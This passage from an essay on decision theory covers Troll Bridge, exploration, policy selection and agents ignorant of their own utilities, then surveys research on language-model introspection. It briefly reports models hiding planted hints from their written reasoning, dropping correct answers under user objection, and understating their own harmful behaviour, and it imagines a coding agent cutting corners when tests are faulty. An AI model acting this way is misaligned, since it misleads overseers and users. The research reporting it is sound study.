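A reader raised another difficulty in the comments on Demski's proposal, using a problem called Troll Bridge. *Troll Bridge* credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". The agent is certain of everything it can prove, and it follows a form of the chicken rule, crossing if it ever gives crossing probability zero. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher expected utility, and stays put if they tie. Crossing because of the chicken rule counts as a dumb reason. The agent can then reason as follows:

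1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose the agent crosses anyway. Crossing had an expected utility of −10, so the agent did not cross because that looked better. The chicken rule must have made it cross, and the troll blows up the bridge.
3. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.
4. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

The agent therefore refuses to cross, although it could have crossed safely if it had judged crossing to be better. Any loss from the explosion, even 0.000001, would be enough to make it give up the 10, because it would still be certain that the explosion would happen if it crossed.

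The chicken rule could make this agent cross only if its logic were inconsistent. Crossing is therefore evidence of inconsistency, and by the Law of Logical Causality the agent should treat the consistency of arithmetic as an effect of whether it crosses. Demski agreed with the reader that the law seems to imply this and seems to cause the agent's problem.

Another reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because an agent that proves its own consistency really is inconsistent. Demski compared the agent to a chess player, who has to work out what a move leads to without first assuming that only a madman would make it. Otherwise the player's reasoning can be circular, like that of the agent that always took the left path. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski grants that an agent can pass Troll Bridge "easily" if it has a separate notion of what its acts would bring about.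 Eisenstat had presented the problem as an argument for CDT in this broad sense, and Demski had long been skeptical of it.

Demski also came to doubt the earlier proof after a discussion with Fallenstein. The proof's causal diagrams cannot represent the case of the researcher who e-mails a stock-trading agent to demand $100 million. Paying clearly does not prevent a scandal. But if the researcher also foresaw the agent's experiments, the agent could not learn this by experimenting, because there would be no scandal whenever it paid in response to her message. Demski had expected to dismiss any causal claim that an agent could not learn by experimenting, but found this one hard to dismiss and did not know where it came from.

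### Random deviations and deliberate choices

In the last row of the table, the agent cooperates only by random deviation, so the figure of 0.01 doesn't cover a *decision* to cooperate. The figures for the smoker's slips have the same limitation. A causal theorist would use the 0.01 anyway, since neither a decision nor a deviation affects the copy. An evidentialist can object that the copy runs the same program and would probably reach the same decision.

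The difference between a deviation and a decision also matters in situations without copies. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code. An exploratory theft may be profitable, since the interviewer can't foresee it and may not think a single anomaly worth punishing. But if the agent stole as a matter of policy, it would never get the job. The agent would learn accurate information about unpredictable thefts from its experiments but be misled about predictable ones.

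*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem for self-driving cars. Suppose a car chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it chose, so they treat it the same way every day, and the experiment may favor careful driving. But if a fleet always drives carefully, people learn that they can cut in front of its cars. Journeys then take longer than the experiment suggested, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

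Bell and colleagues also prove a result about agents that learn a value for each act from the rewards that follow it. If such an agent's estimates become accurate and it increasingly takes the act with the highest estimate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one whose acts are all optimal given that the agent has that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the chance of a full box equals the agent's probability of taking one box, p. Taking one box then pays 10p on average, and taking both pays 5 more. The policy's average reward is 5 + 5p, so the best policy is always to take one box, for a reward of 10. But an agent that explores enough will learn that taking both boxes pays more whatever the value of p. If it settles on any policy, it will be to take both boxes, for a reward of 5.

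This is close to Demski's argument, recast as a learning process. The learner estimates what follows each act under its current policy, so its estimates leave out the policy's effect on the predictor. A learner that stopped exploring too early could end up richer, because it might settle on one-boxing without ever forming a good estimate for two-boxing. The result changes if the predictor foresees the act itself, rather than just the policy, with a fixed accuracy. The learner then faces an ordinary problem and can discover which act pays more.

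A comment on *Predictable Exploration* describes exploration as cutting logical links between the agent and anything that predicts it. That is useful in a game where the agent wants to be unpredictable, but it also removes helpful links, such as a partner's ability to foresee cooperation. For a causal theorist, cutting the links is the purpose of the experiment, just as a medical trial assigns a drug at random to separate its effects from doctors' reasons for prescribing it. Both views are reasonable, since a random deviation shows what one act brings about while the policy stays as it is, but not what a different policy would bring about.

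The troll can exploit this difference too. If it blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses to explore, every exploratory crossing ends in an explosion, although a deliberate crossing would be safe. *Troll Bridge* describes a logical-inductor agent that may cross deliberately for a long time, earning 10 each round. Eventually it finds the proof that crossing leads to disaster, and it stops crossing.

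### Choosing a policy instead of an act

An agent that cares how it would do under a different policy could compare policies directly. In the copy example, suppose both players cooperate with probability p and deviate independently. Each player's expected payoff is then 1 + 3p − p². The cooperative policy yields about 2.99 and the defecting one about 1.03, even though defecting is the better act under either policy.

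EDT can't make this comparison if the agent already knows its policy, because conditioning on any other policy gives 0/0 again. Demski makes this point about mixed strategies in *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*. Exploration keeps each act possible under the agent's policy, but does not make any other policy possible.

A designer can avoid this problem by giving the agent a function from policies to outcomes. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, did so in a set of computer experiments. An infra-Bayesian agent judges its options by their worst expected result across a set of hypotheses when it has no grounds for assigning probabilities to them. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The agent chooses a probability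 p of taking one box, and a predictor with accuracy α reads this policy and predicts one-boxing with probability

(2α − 1) × p + (1 − α).

The policy's expected reward is therefore

(20α − 11) × p + 11 − 10α.

The expected payoff increases with p, the probability of taking one box, when the accuracy α is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, always taking one box earns an average of 9, and always taking both earns 2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy, one-boxing when accuracy was above 0.55 and two-boxing when it was below.

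The experiment supports a narrower claim than the one Aryal and colleagues make, which is that their agent succeeds where classical decision theories fail to model the causal structure. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start and had nothing to learn, so its method of handling unknown probabilities made little difference. An ordinary agent that maximised expected reward over the same policies would have chosen the same way. A causal theorist could also endorse the choice, because the policy influences the prediction. In the simulation, the agent selects its policy before the predictor reads it, whereas in Newcomb's original problem the prediction comes first. Aryal and colleagues add that an evidential agent would also take one box here. By Demski's argument, this holds only if the agent is still uncertain of its policy. An evidential agent that knew its policy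 and conditioned on a random draw from it would take both boxes.

The function from policies to outcomes also has to be specified. Demski and Garrabrant point out that people who describe a decision problem from outside specify it themselves, by leaving a gap in the world where a different agent could go. In the case of the copy, the function is based on the assumption that both players would change their policies together. Causal and evidential theorists disagree about that assumption.

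An agent can also choose its policy before it knows what it will choose. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) describes an agent that runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses those early beliefs to select a policy. The policy determines how the agent will use the beliefs it forms after more thought. Because the agent is still uncertain about its policy when it selects one, it can condition on each candidate and treat it as evidence about the predictor.

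Suppose the agent has more computing power than Newcomb's predictor and can calculate the prediction exactly. The predictor fills the opaque box if it is at least 95 percent confident that the agent will take only that box. If the agent calculates the prediction before choosing, it will see that the contents are settled and take both boxes. The predictor can foresee this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. If the agent commits early to one-boxing, it gets $1,000,000. It could even take both boxes slightly less than 5 percent of the time and average almost $50 more. Choosing a policy early also solves the e-mail case, since the agent then chooses never to pay.

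Committing to a fixed act can backfire when others can see the commitment, since an agent that predictably cooperates invites defection. *Predictable Exploration* therefore proposes that agents try out rules for responding to others, such as cooperating with slightly higher probability than they expect the other player to. A player that wants the most from this rule should cooperate, though a shrewder one might defect anyway and wait for a more generous rule. More recently, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched conditions under which agents that choose policies in this way would keep their decision rule over time.

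Early selection does not solve Troll Bridge, because if the time the agent spends at the early stage keeps growing, it will eventually find the misleading proof there. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* calls the method a "dirty trick" and gives no principle for how early the agent should choose. An agent that chooses too early may have beliefs too crude to pick a sensible policy, while one that waits too long may already know what the predictor has done or which policy it will choose.

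## What to do when the agent cannot see what drives its choice

An agent must know fairly well how it decides in order to foresee where its deliberation will end or to pick a sensible policy in advance. In 1981 Lewis asked what decision theory should recommend to people who lack that knowledge. In a passage that Huttegger quotes, he grants that the tickle defense shows that fully rational agents never face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he denies that decision theory is only for such agents. A partly rational person may still be in a "moderate Newcomb problem", either because something besides her beliefs and desires influences her choices, or because she can't quite tell how strong they are before she acts.

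Eells assumes that the hidden cause affects the agent's choices only through her beliefs and desires, and that she is certain of her desires. The first assumption fails if an outside influence also affects her choices. The second already failed for the smoker who was less than about 97 percent sure of her craving, and under EDT she should abstain.

Huttegger replies that CDT is also demanding, because agents who use it need a probability for every relevant hypothesis about what causes what. He treats how well imperfect agents can use a theory as a separate question. In his view, neither formula can guide an agent who has no access to her own probabilities and utilities. Following the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, he adds that this access needn't be conscious, since a person can have unconscious beliefs about her beliefs.

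This reply conflates two kinds of access. Following EDT requires an agent's utilities to guide her choice, but it doesn't require them to inform her beliefs about what kind of person she is. For example, someone can reliably pick the food she likes best and still be a poor judge of her own tastes.

Huttegger introduces the notion of *integrity* for agents moved by something other than their attitudes. A decision maker acts with integrity if she chooses purely on the basis of her probabilities, her utilities and a decision rule she regards as correct. If she has learned all she can about her attitudes and still thinks her choice of boxes is evidence about the prediction, she must believe that some other factor is influencing her choice, and therefore that she is not acting with integrity. Huttegger concludes that EDT and CDT conflict only when an agent expects not to be fully effective, and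 he thinks CDT's followers are no better off in that respect. A causal theorist in this state takes both boxes without believing that her reasons alone determine her choice, so she may choose "correctly for the wrong reasons".

Integrity helps identify where EDT and CDT disagree, but it leaves Lewis's question open. An agent without integrity still has to choose, and EDT still recommends taking one box while CDT recommends taking two.

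### Using attitudes that the agent doesn't know she has

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, study agents who are unsure of their own credences, utilities and available acts. They think this describes everyone. For example, nobody can feel the difference between a credence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358. The philosopher Timothy Williamson calls a condition *luminous* if an agent can know that it holds whenever it holds. Isaacs and Levinstein argue that attitudes are not luminous.

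This kind of ignorance can cost an agent money. Suppose Jane's credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she considers the two equally likely, whether or not it rains. Someone offers her two tickets at 25 cents each. One pays $1 if it rains and her credence is 0.4, and the other pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence is 0.6. If her credence is 0.6, the rain ticket seems to be worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 cents, so she buys it, but it can't win because her credence isn't 0.4. If her credence is 0.4, she buys the other ticket by the same calculation, and it can't win either, so she loses 25 cents in both cases.

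Isaacs and Levinstein's remedy is to calculate expected utility from the agent's credences *conditional on her actual decision situation*, which consists of her credences, utilities and available acts, whether or not she knows what they are. They call a theory that does this self-confident. Under a self-confident theory, Jane buys the ticket that can win. If her credence is 0.6, the formula values the rain ticket at nothing and the dry-weather ticket, which wins with probability 0.4, at 40 cents. If her credence is 0.4, the values are swapped.

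EDT's formula then uses P(S | A and D) instead of P(S | A), where D is the actual decision situation. D has the same role as Eells's metatickle, except that the agent needn't be certain of D.

Isaacs and Levinstein apply this to a smoker named Susan, who has been offered a Camel. She would rather smoke than not, but she isn't sure whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros. She thinks that one of these tastes goes with a condition that causes both smoking and cancer. In fact she prefers Camels and believes that this is the dangerous taste, but she isn't sure that she believes it. Standard EDT recommends refusing the cigarette, since accepting it would be evidence that she prefers Camels. Susan can't work this out, because she doesn't know her own credences. Self-confident EDT recommends smoking, and she can work that out by considering each taste in turn, because once the formula takes her taste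 as given, accepting the cigarette adds no evidence about the condition.

The drawback is some very odd behavior. A self-confident agent would bet her life for a nickel that she is in exactly the decision situation she is in fact in. She would win, but she might expect to die and have no idea why she had accepted. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that no theory can fully guide someone who doesn't know her own mind. A woman who doesn't know her credence in rain can't tell which bets on rain maximise her expected utility either.

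That answer works better for a machine than for a person. Isaacs and Levinstein imagine building a robot, Hal, that will never be certain of its own credences and utilities. Its designer can still write a choice rule that uses them directly. A person has no designer to do this, and advice that depends on facts she can't discover can hardly guide her.

Self-confident EDT also addresses only half of Lewis's worry, because it doesn't deal with influences outside the agent's attitudes, such as whatever makes van Fraassen's prisoner slip. The formula can bring back the problem of zero-probability acts too. If an agent is certain which decision rule she follows, her actual decision situation may imply what she will do, so that every other act has probability zero conditional on D.

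### Robots that don't know their own utility function

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski imagines robots that, unlike the AI systems Fallenstein had in mind, don't know their own goals. Each robot has a world-model that holds its probabilities and a separate decision module that uses those probabilities and the robot's utility function to score the available actions. The world-model contains no information about the utility function and can't observe the decision module. The robot can therefore learn what it wants only from its own actions.

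Half of the robots are smoke-lovers, which value smoking at 10. The others value it at −1 because cigarettes cost something. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. Every robot values its own destruction at −100. Each robot knows all of this except its own type.

| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
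| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

Suppose the robots follow EDT with epsilon-exploration. The robots that don't care for smoking smoke only when they explore. What a smoke-lover should do depends on what other smoke-lovers do, because their habits determine how strongly smoking indicates that a robot is on the list. A reader worked out the balance in the comments. If smoke-lovers smoke k times as often as the exploration rate, and smoking is still rare, then

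P(smoke-lover | smoking) = k / (k + 1),

while the probability of being a smoke-lover given abstaining stays close to one half. For a smoke-lover, smoking is therefore worth 10 − 100k/(k + 1), and abstaining is worth about −50.

| How often smoke-lovers smoke | P(smoke-lover, given smoking) | V(smoke) | V(abstain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the exploration rate | 0.5 | −40 | −50 |
| 1.5 times that rate | 0.6 | −50 | −50 |
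| 9 times that rate | 0.9 | −80 | −50 |
| Nearly always | Almost 1 | About −90 | About 0 |

If smoke-lovers smoked only when exploring, smoking would be no evidence that the hunter was coming, and they would want to smoke. But smoking would be almost conclusive evidence of the hunter if they nearly always smoked, and they would want to stop. They settle on smoking at 1.5 times the exploration rate, where smoking and not smoking look equally good to them. With exploration at 1 percent, a smoke-lover smokes about 1.5 percent of the time, so it gives up nearly all of the 10 points that smoking would bring, even though smoking never affects the hunter.

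CDT holds the probability of destruction at one half, so a smoke-lover expects −40 from smoking and −50 from not smoking, and it smokes. A smoke-lover that knew its type would expect −90 and −100, and would smoke under either theory. So EDT goes wrong here only because the robots don't know their own utility function.

Choosing a policy early protected the EDT agent from the e-mail scheme, but it doesn't help here. A robot's utility function shapes its choice no matter how early it chooses, so choosing a policy of smoking would be evidence that the robot is a smoke-lover.

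Another commenter blamed an inconsistency in the calculation. A smoke-lover considers that it might be the other type, but even then it values the outcome as a smoke-lover would. The commenter suggested valuing each possibility by the utilities the robot would have in it. Both types would then get the same scores and act alike, so smoking would not be evidence of a robot's type. With the payoffs above, smoking is worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining is worth −50, so every robot smokes. This removes the misleading evidence, but robots that dislike smoking now smoke too, because they no longer act on their own desires.

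### The reversed case

The same commenter showed that a robot's ignorance of its utility function can hurt CDT as well. In the new case, the robots don't care whether they live or die. A smoke-lover gains 10 from the happiness of smoking, but afterward it becomes sick and loses 100 unless the hunter destroys it first. For the other type, smoking is worth −100 in any case. Abstaining is worth 0 to either type.

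A smoke-lover that follows CDT gives itself a probability of one half of being on the hunter's list. Smoking is then worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40,

so it abstains and gets 0. But the hunter is certain to destroy it, because it is a smoke-lover, so smoking would have brought 10. A smoke-lover that follows EDT reasons that a robot of the other type would never choose to smoke. If it smokes, it must be a smoke-lover, and smoking is worth about 10. It smokes and gains.

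EDT's success here depends on how often smoke-lovers already smoke, though. Once the robots explore at random, some that aren't smoke-lovers also smoke. Smoking then has a positive value for a smoke-lover only if a robot that smokes has a probability above 0.9 of being a smoke-lover. That requires smoke-lovers to already smoke at more than nine times the exploration rate. If they rarely smoke, EDT recommends abstaining too.

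A third commenter defended CDT by retelling the case with a magic sword. The sword guides a good person to heroic deeds, which a good person values at 10, and makes an evil person itch for life. A woman who is good but thinks she is probably evil should leave the sword alone. She might notice a warm feeling at the thought of wielding it and infer that she is good. But that feeling, a "tickle" in Eells's terms, is extra information of a kind the robots don't have.

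The reply is right about what the robot's world-model supports. CDT's recommendation is a good one given the robot's poor information, and the sword makes its caution look sensible. Isaacs and Levinstein would still object, because they hold that a rational agent never chooses an act that must turn out worse given her actual credences, utilities and options. Abstaining must turn out worse for a smoke-lover here, since being a smoke-lover guarantees that the hunter will come.

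Demski tried to handle both cases with a rule that compares each act with its alternative while holding fixed what the act would reveal about the robot. But the commenter who devised the reversed case pointed out that the rule gives smoking a score of 10 there and abstaining a score of at least 40, and Demski accepted the correction. The self-confident theories do better because they condition on the smoke-lover's actual utility function. Given that function, destruction is certain, so smoking scores −90 and abstaining −100 in Demski's case, and smoking scores 10 and abstaining 0 in the reversed one. EDT and CDT agree on both. The two cases therefore favor a choice rule that uses the robot's utility function as information as well as a goal, but they give much less support for choosing CDT over EDT.

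### What language models can tell about themselves

Demski calls the robots badly designed but thinks their ignorance is a realistic extrapolation of current AI systems. Experiments on large language models are relevant to this claim, although most test whether a model has *privileged access* to its own states. A model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioral data lacks.

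Eells's tickle defense requires the agent to know her beliefs and desires, but it doesn't require privileged access, since a written record of them would serve as well as introspection. Privileged access does matter when the hidden state is a prediction, because the predictor is an outside observer. If the predictor has more information about how a model chooses than the model has, the choice remains evidence of what was predicted. Huttegger concedes that deliberation may not remove the correlation between the choice and the prediction in this situation.

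In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues reported evidence of privileged access. They trained one model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first model's behavior from the same information. The first model's predictions were more accurate. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel note that it could have made them by simulating its own answer, without representing its internal states as such. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), other researchers found that models are generally better at predicting similar models, and that this explained the whole advantage because a model is most similar to itself.

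An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) comes closer to Eells's condition. They trained models to classify cases by giving randomly generated weights to different features, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Singh and colleagues say the experiment had strong controls against the models inferring the weights from the input. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have used stored knowledge instead of monitoring their decisions live, but stored knowledge would be enough for a metatickle. The experiment is the best evidence here that a model can describe what drives its choices, though only for a weighting that the experimenters had trained into it.

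Newer results are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers help other models predict what it will do, and help more than explanations of the same behavior by models from other families, even stronger ones. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, learned to judge claims about what would change their answers. Both improved substantially, but each did just as well when trained on the same data about the other model. The improvement therefore came from what the data taught them about a model's behavior, and they had no added advantage when that model was themselves.

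Some apparent successes come from cues that anyone could use. In one experiment, a language model wrote a sentence and could then identify its own sampling temperature, which is part of its policy because it helps set how random its outputs are. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a follow-up in which the model generally reported a low temperature when the prompt asked for a "factual" sentence, and a different model that saw the same text guessed the temperature equally well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that such reports may reflect general reasoning about systems like language models.

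Singh and colleagues found a similar shortcut in experiments where models learned to predict labels computed from their own internal activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. When the labels were unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

A different problem arises when an agent lacks integrity, because influences can then bypass its reasons. Experimenters can create such an influence in a language model by adding to its activations a pattern that represents some concept. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found that Claude models could sometimes detect this. Singh and colleagues then added trials in which the prompt alone pushed a model toward the concept. The four models they tested often reported interference in those trials too, even when explicitly instructed to distinguish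 it from the effect of the prompt. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models notice something unusual, but that there is no evidence that the models recognise tampering as such. They could not run the experiment on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

Models also miss more ordinary influences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments in which models used hints that researchers had planted in a prompt, but their written reasoning mentioned the hints in only a minority of cases. Similarly, participants in classic psychological experiments confidently gave reasons that demonstrably had not caused their choices. Lewis's partly rational agent is therefore not unusual among people or machines.

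Ackerman's *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) tested whether 28 language models could tell when they lacked information. In a text game, a model could give up half a point to ask a teammate what a container held. This was worth doing only if someone might have changed the contents after the model's character had left the room. None of the models did notably better than chance when they had to act at once, but several recent ones matched human players when they could reason in writing first. The game doesn't test whether a model can predict its own act, but the results suggest that the same model could satisfy part of Eells's condition after reasoning and fail it when it has to answer immediately.

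### An average rate and the present act

The largest of these studies concerns how models behave on average. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested twelve models, counting three twice because they ran those both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used nine evaluations of behavior such as bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules. In one, they measured for each school or university subject how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked the model to predict its own rates and calculated the correlation between predictions and behavior. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behavior, and 0 means they show no such relation.

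| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its report, after seeing its own measured record | 0.19 |
| A separate model's forecast from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's report, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions | 0.28 |
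| The average of other models' reports about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
| The average measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behavior no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Its answers about itself also matched other models' behavior almost as well as its own. Models gave lower rates for harmful behavior when asked about themselves, by an average of 0.15 if they had only a description to go on. Blandfort and Pawar found no clear improvement in the self-reports of the most capable models, though their data could not rule out a small one.

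A low score means little when all models behave alike, because each model then has hardly anything specific to itself to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that this was true of the general knowledge test, where only about 4 percent of the reliable variation was specific to a model. On tests of whether agents follow a company's rules, up to 97 percent was. Self-reports also did poorly on those tests, but the tests involve long interactions that are hard to predict from the opening alone.

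These results describe the kind of agent that worried Lewis. An outsider who knew only how other models behaved could usually predict a model better than it predicted itself. If such an outsider predicted a model's choice, the choice could still be evidence about the prediction even after the model had consulted its own account of itself. This inference is uncertain because a model's stated probabilities may differ from whatever probabilities guide its behavior. Demski's robots are an extreme example, since their decision modules use a utility function that their world-models can't report.

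Knowing an average rate is also different from predicting the present act. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behavior. Training on average rates improved the models' reports of those rates, and training on single prompts improved their predictions of single responses, but neither skill carried over to the other. Their explanation is that the computation behind a response contains information about that response, whereas an average over many situations is only implicit in the model's weights, so no single computation represents it. The training also changed the behavior the models were learning to predict, so each model partly described its earlier behavior. Formal self-predicting agents have the same problem when a designer adds their policy to the hypotheses they learn from.

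An EDT agent can know exactly how often it chooses an act on average and still gain evidence from choosing it. Suppose that a coding agent cuts corners on 50 percent of tasks with faulty tests and 10 percent of tasks with sound ones, because it responds to signs it can't report that a test is faulty. Half of its tasks have faulty tests, so it cuts corners 30 percent of the time, and it knows this rate. If it cuts corners on the current task, the probability that the test is faulty still rises from 0.5 to 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83. If it had known before acting that its rate on *this* task was 50 percent, it could have inferred that the test was faulty, and the act would have added no further evidence.

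Predicting the present act better than chance is not enough either. An agent may predict a 70 percent chance that it will cut corners without taking into account the sign it is responding to. If it is certain that it will cut corners, the alternative has probability zero and EDT cannot evaluate it.

None of these studies measures screening off itself. Measuring it would require a hidden fact that is correlated with a model's choice but not caused by it. Following the example of Demski's robots, an experimenter could train copies of a model to have one of two tastes, tie the hidden fact to the taste, and ask each copy how probable the fact is. Each copy would answer after describing its own preferences, then answer again supposing that it makes each of the available choices. If the answers match, the description has screened off the choice. A model could pass this test without privileged access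 by reading an accurate record of its own tastes, and it could fail even if it knew its average behavior exactly.
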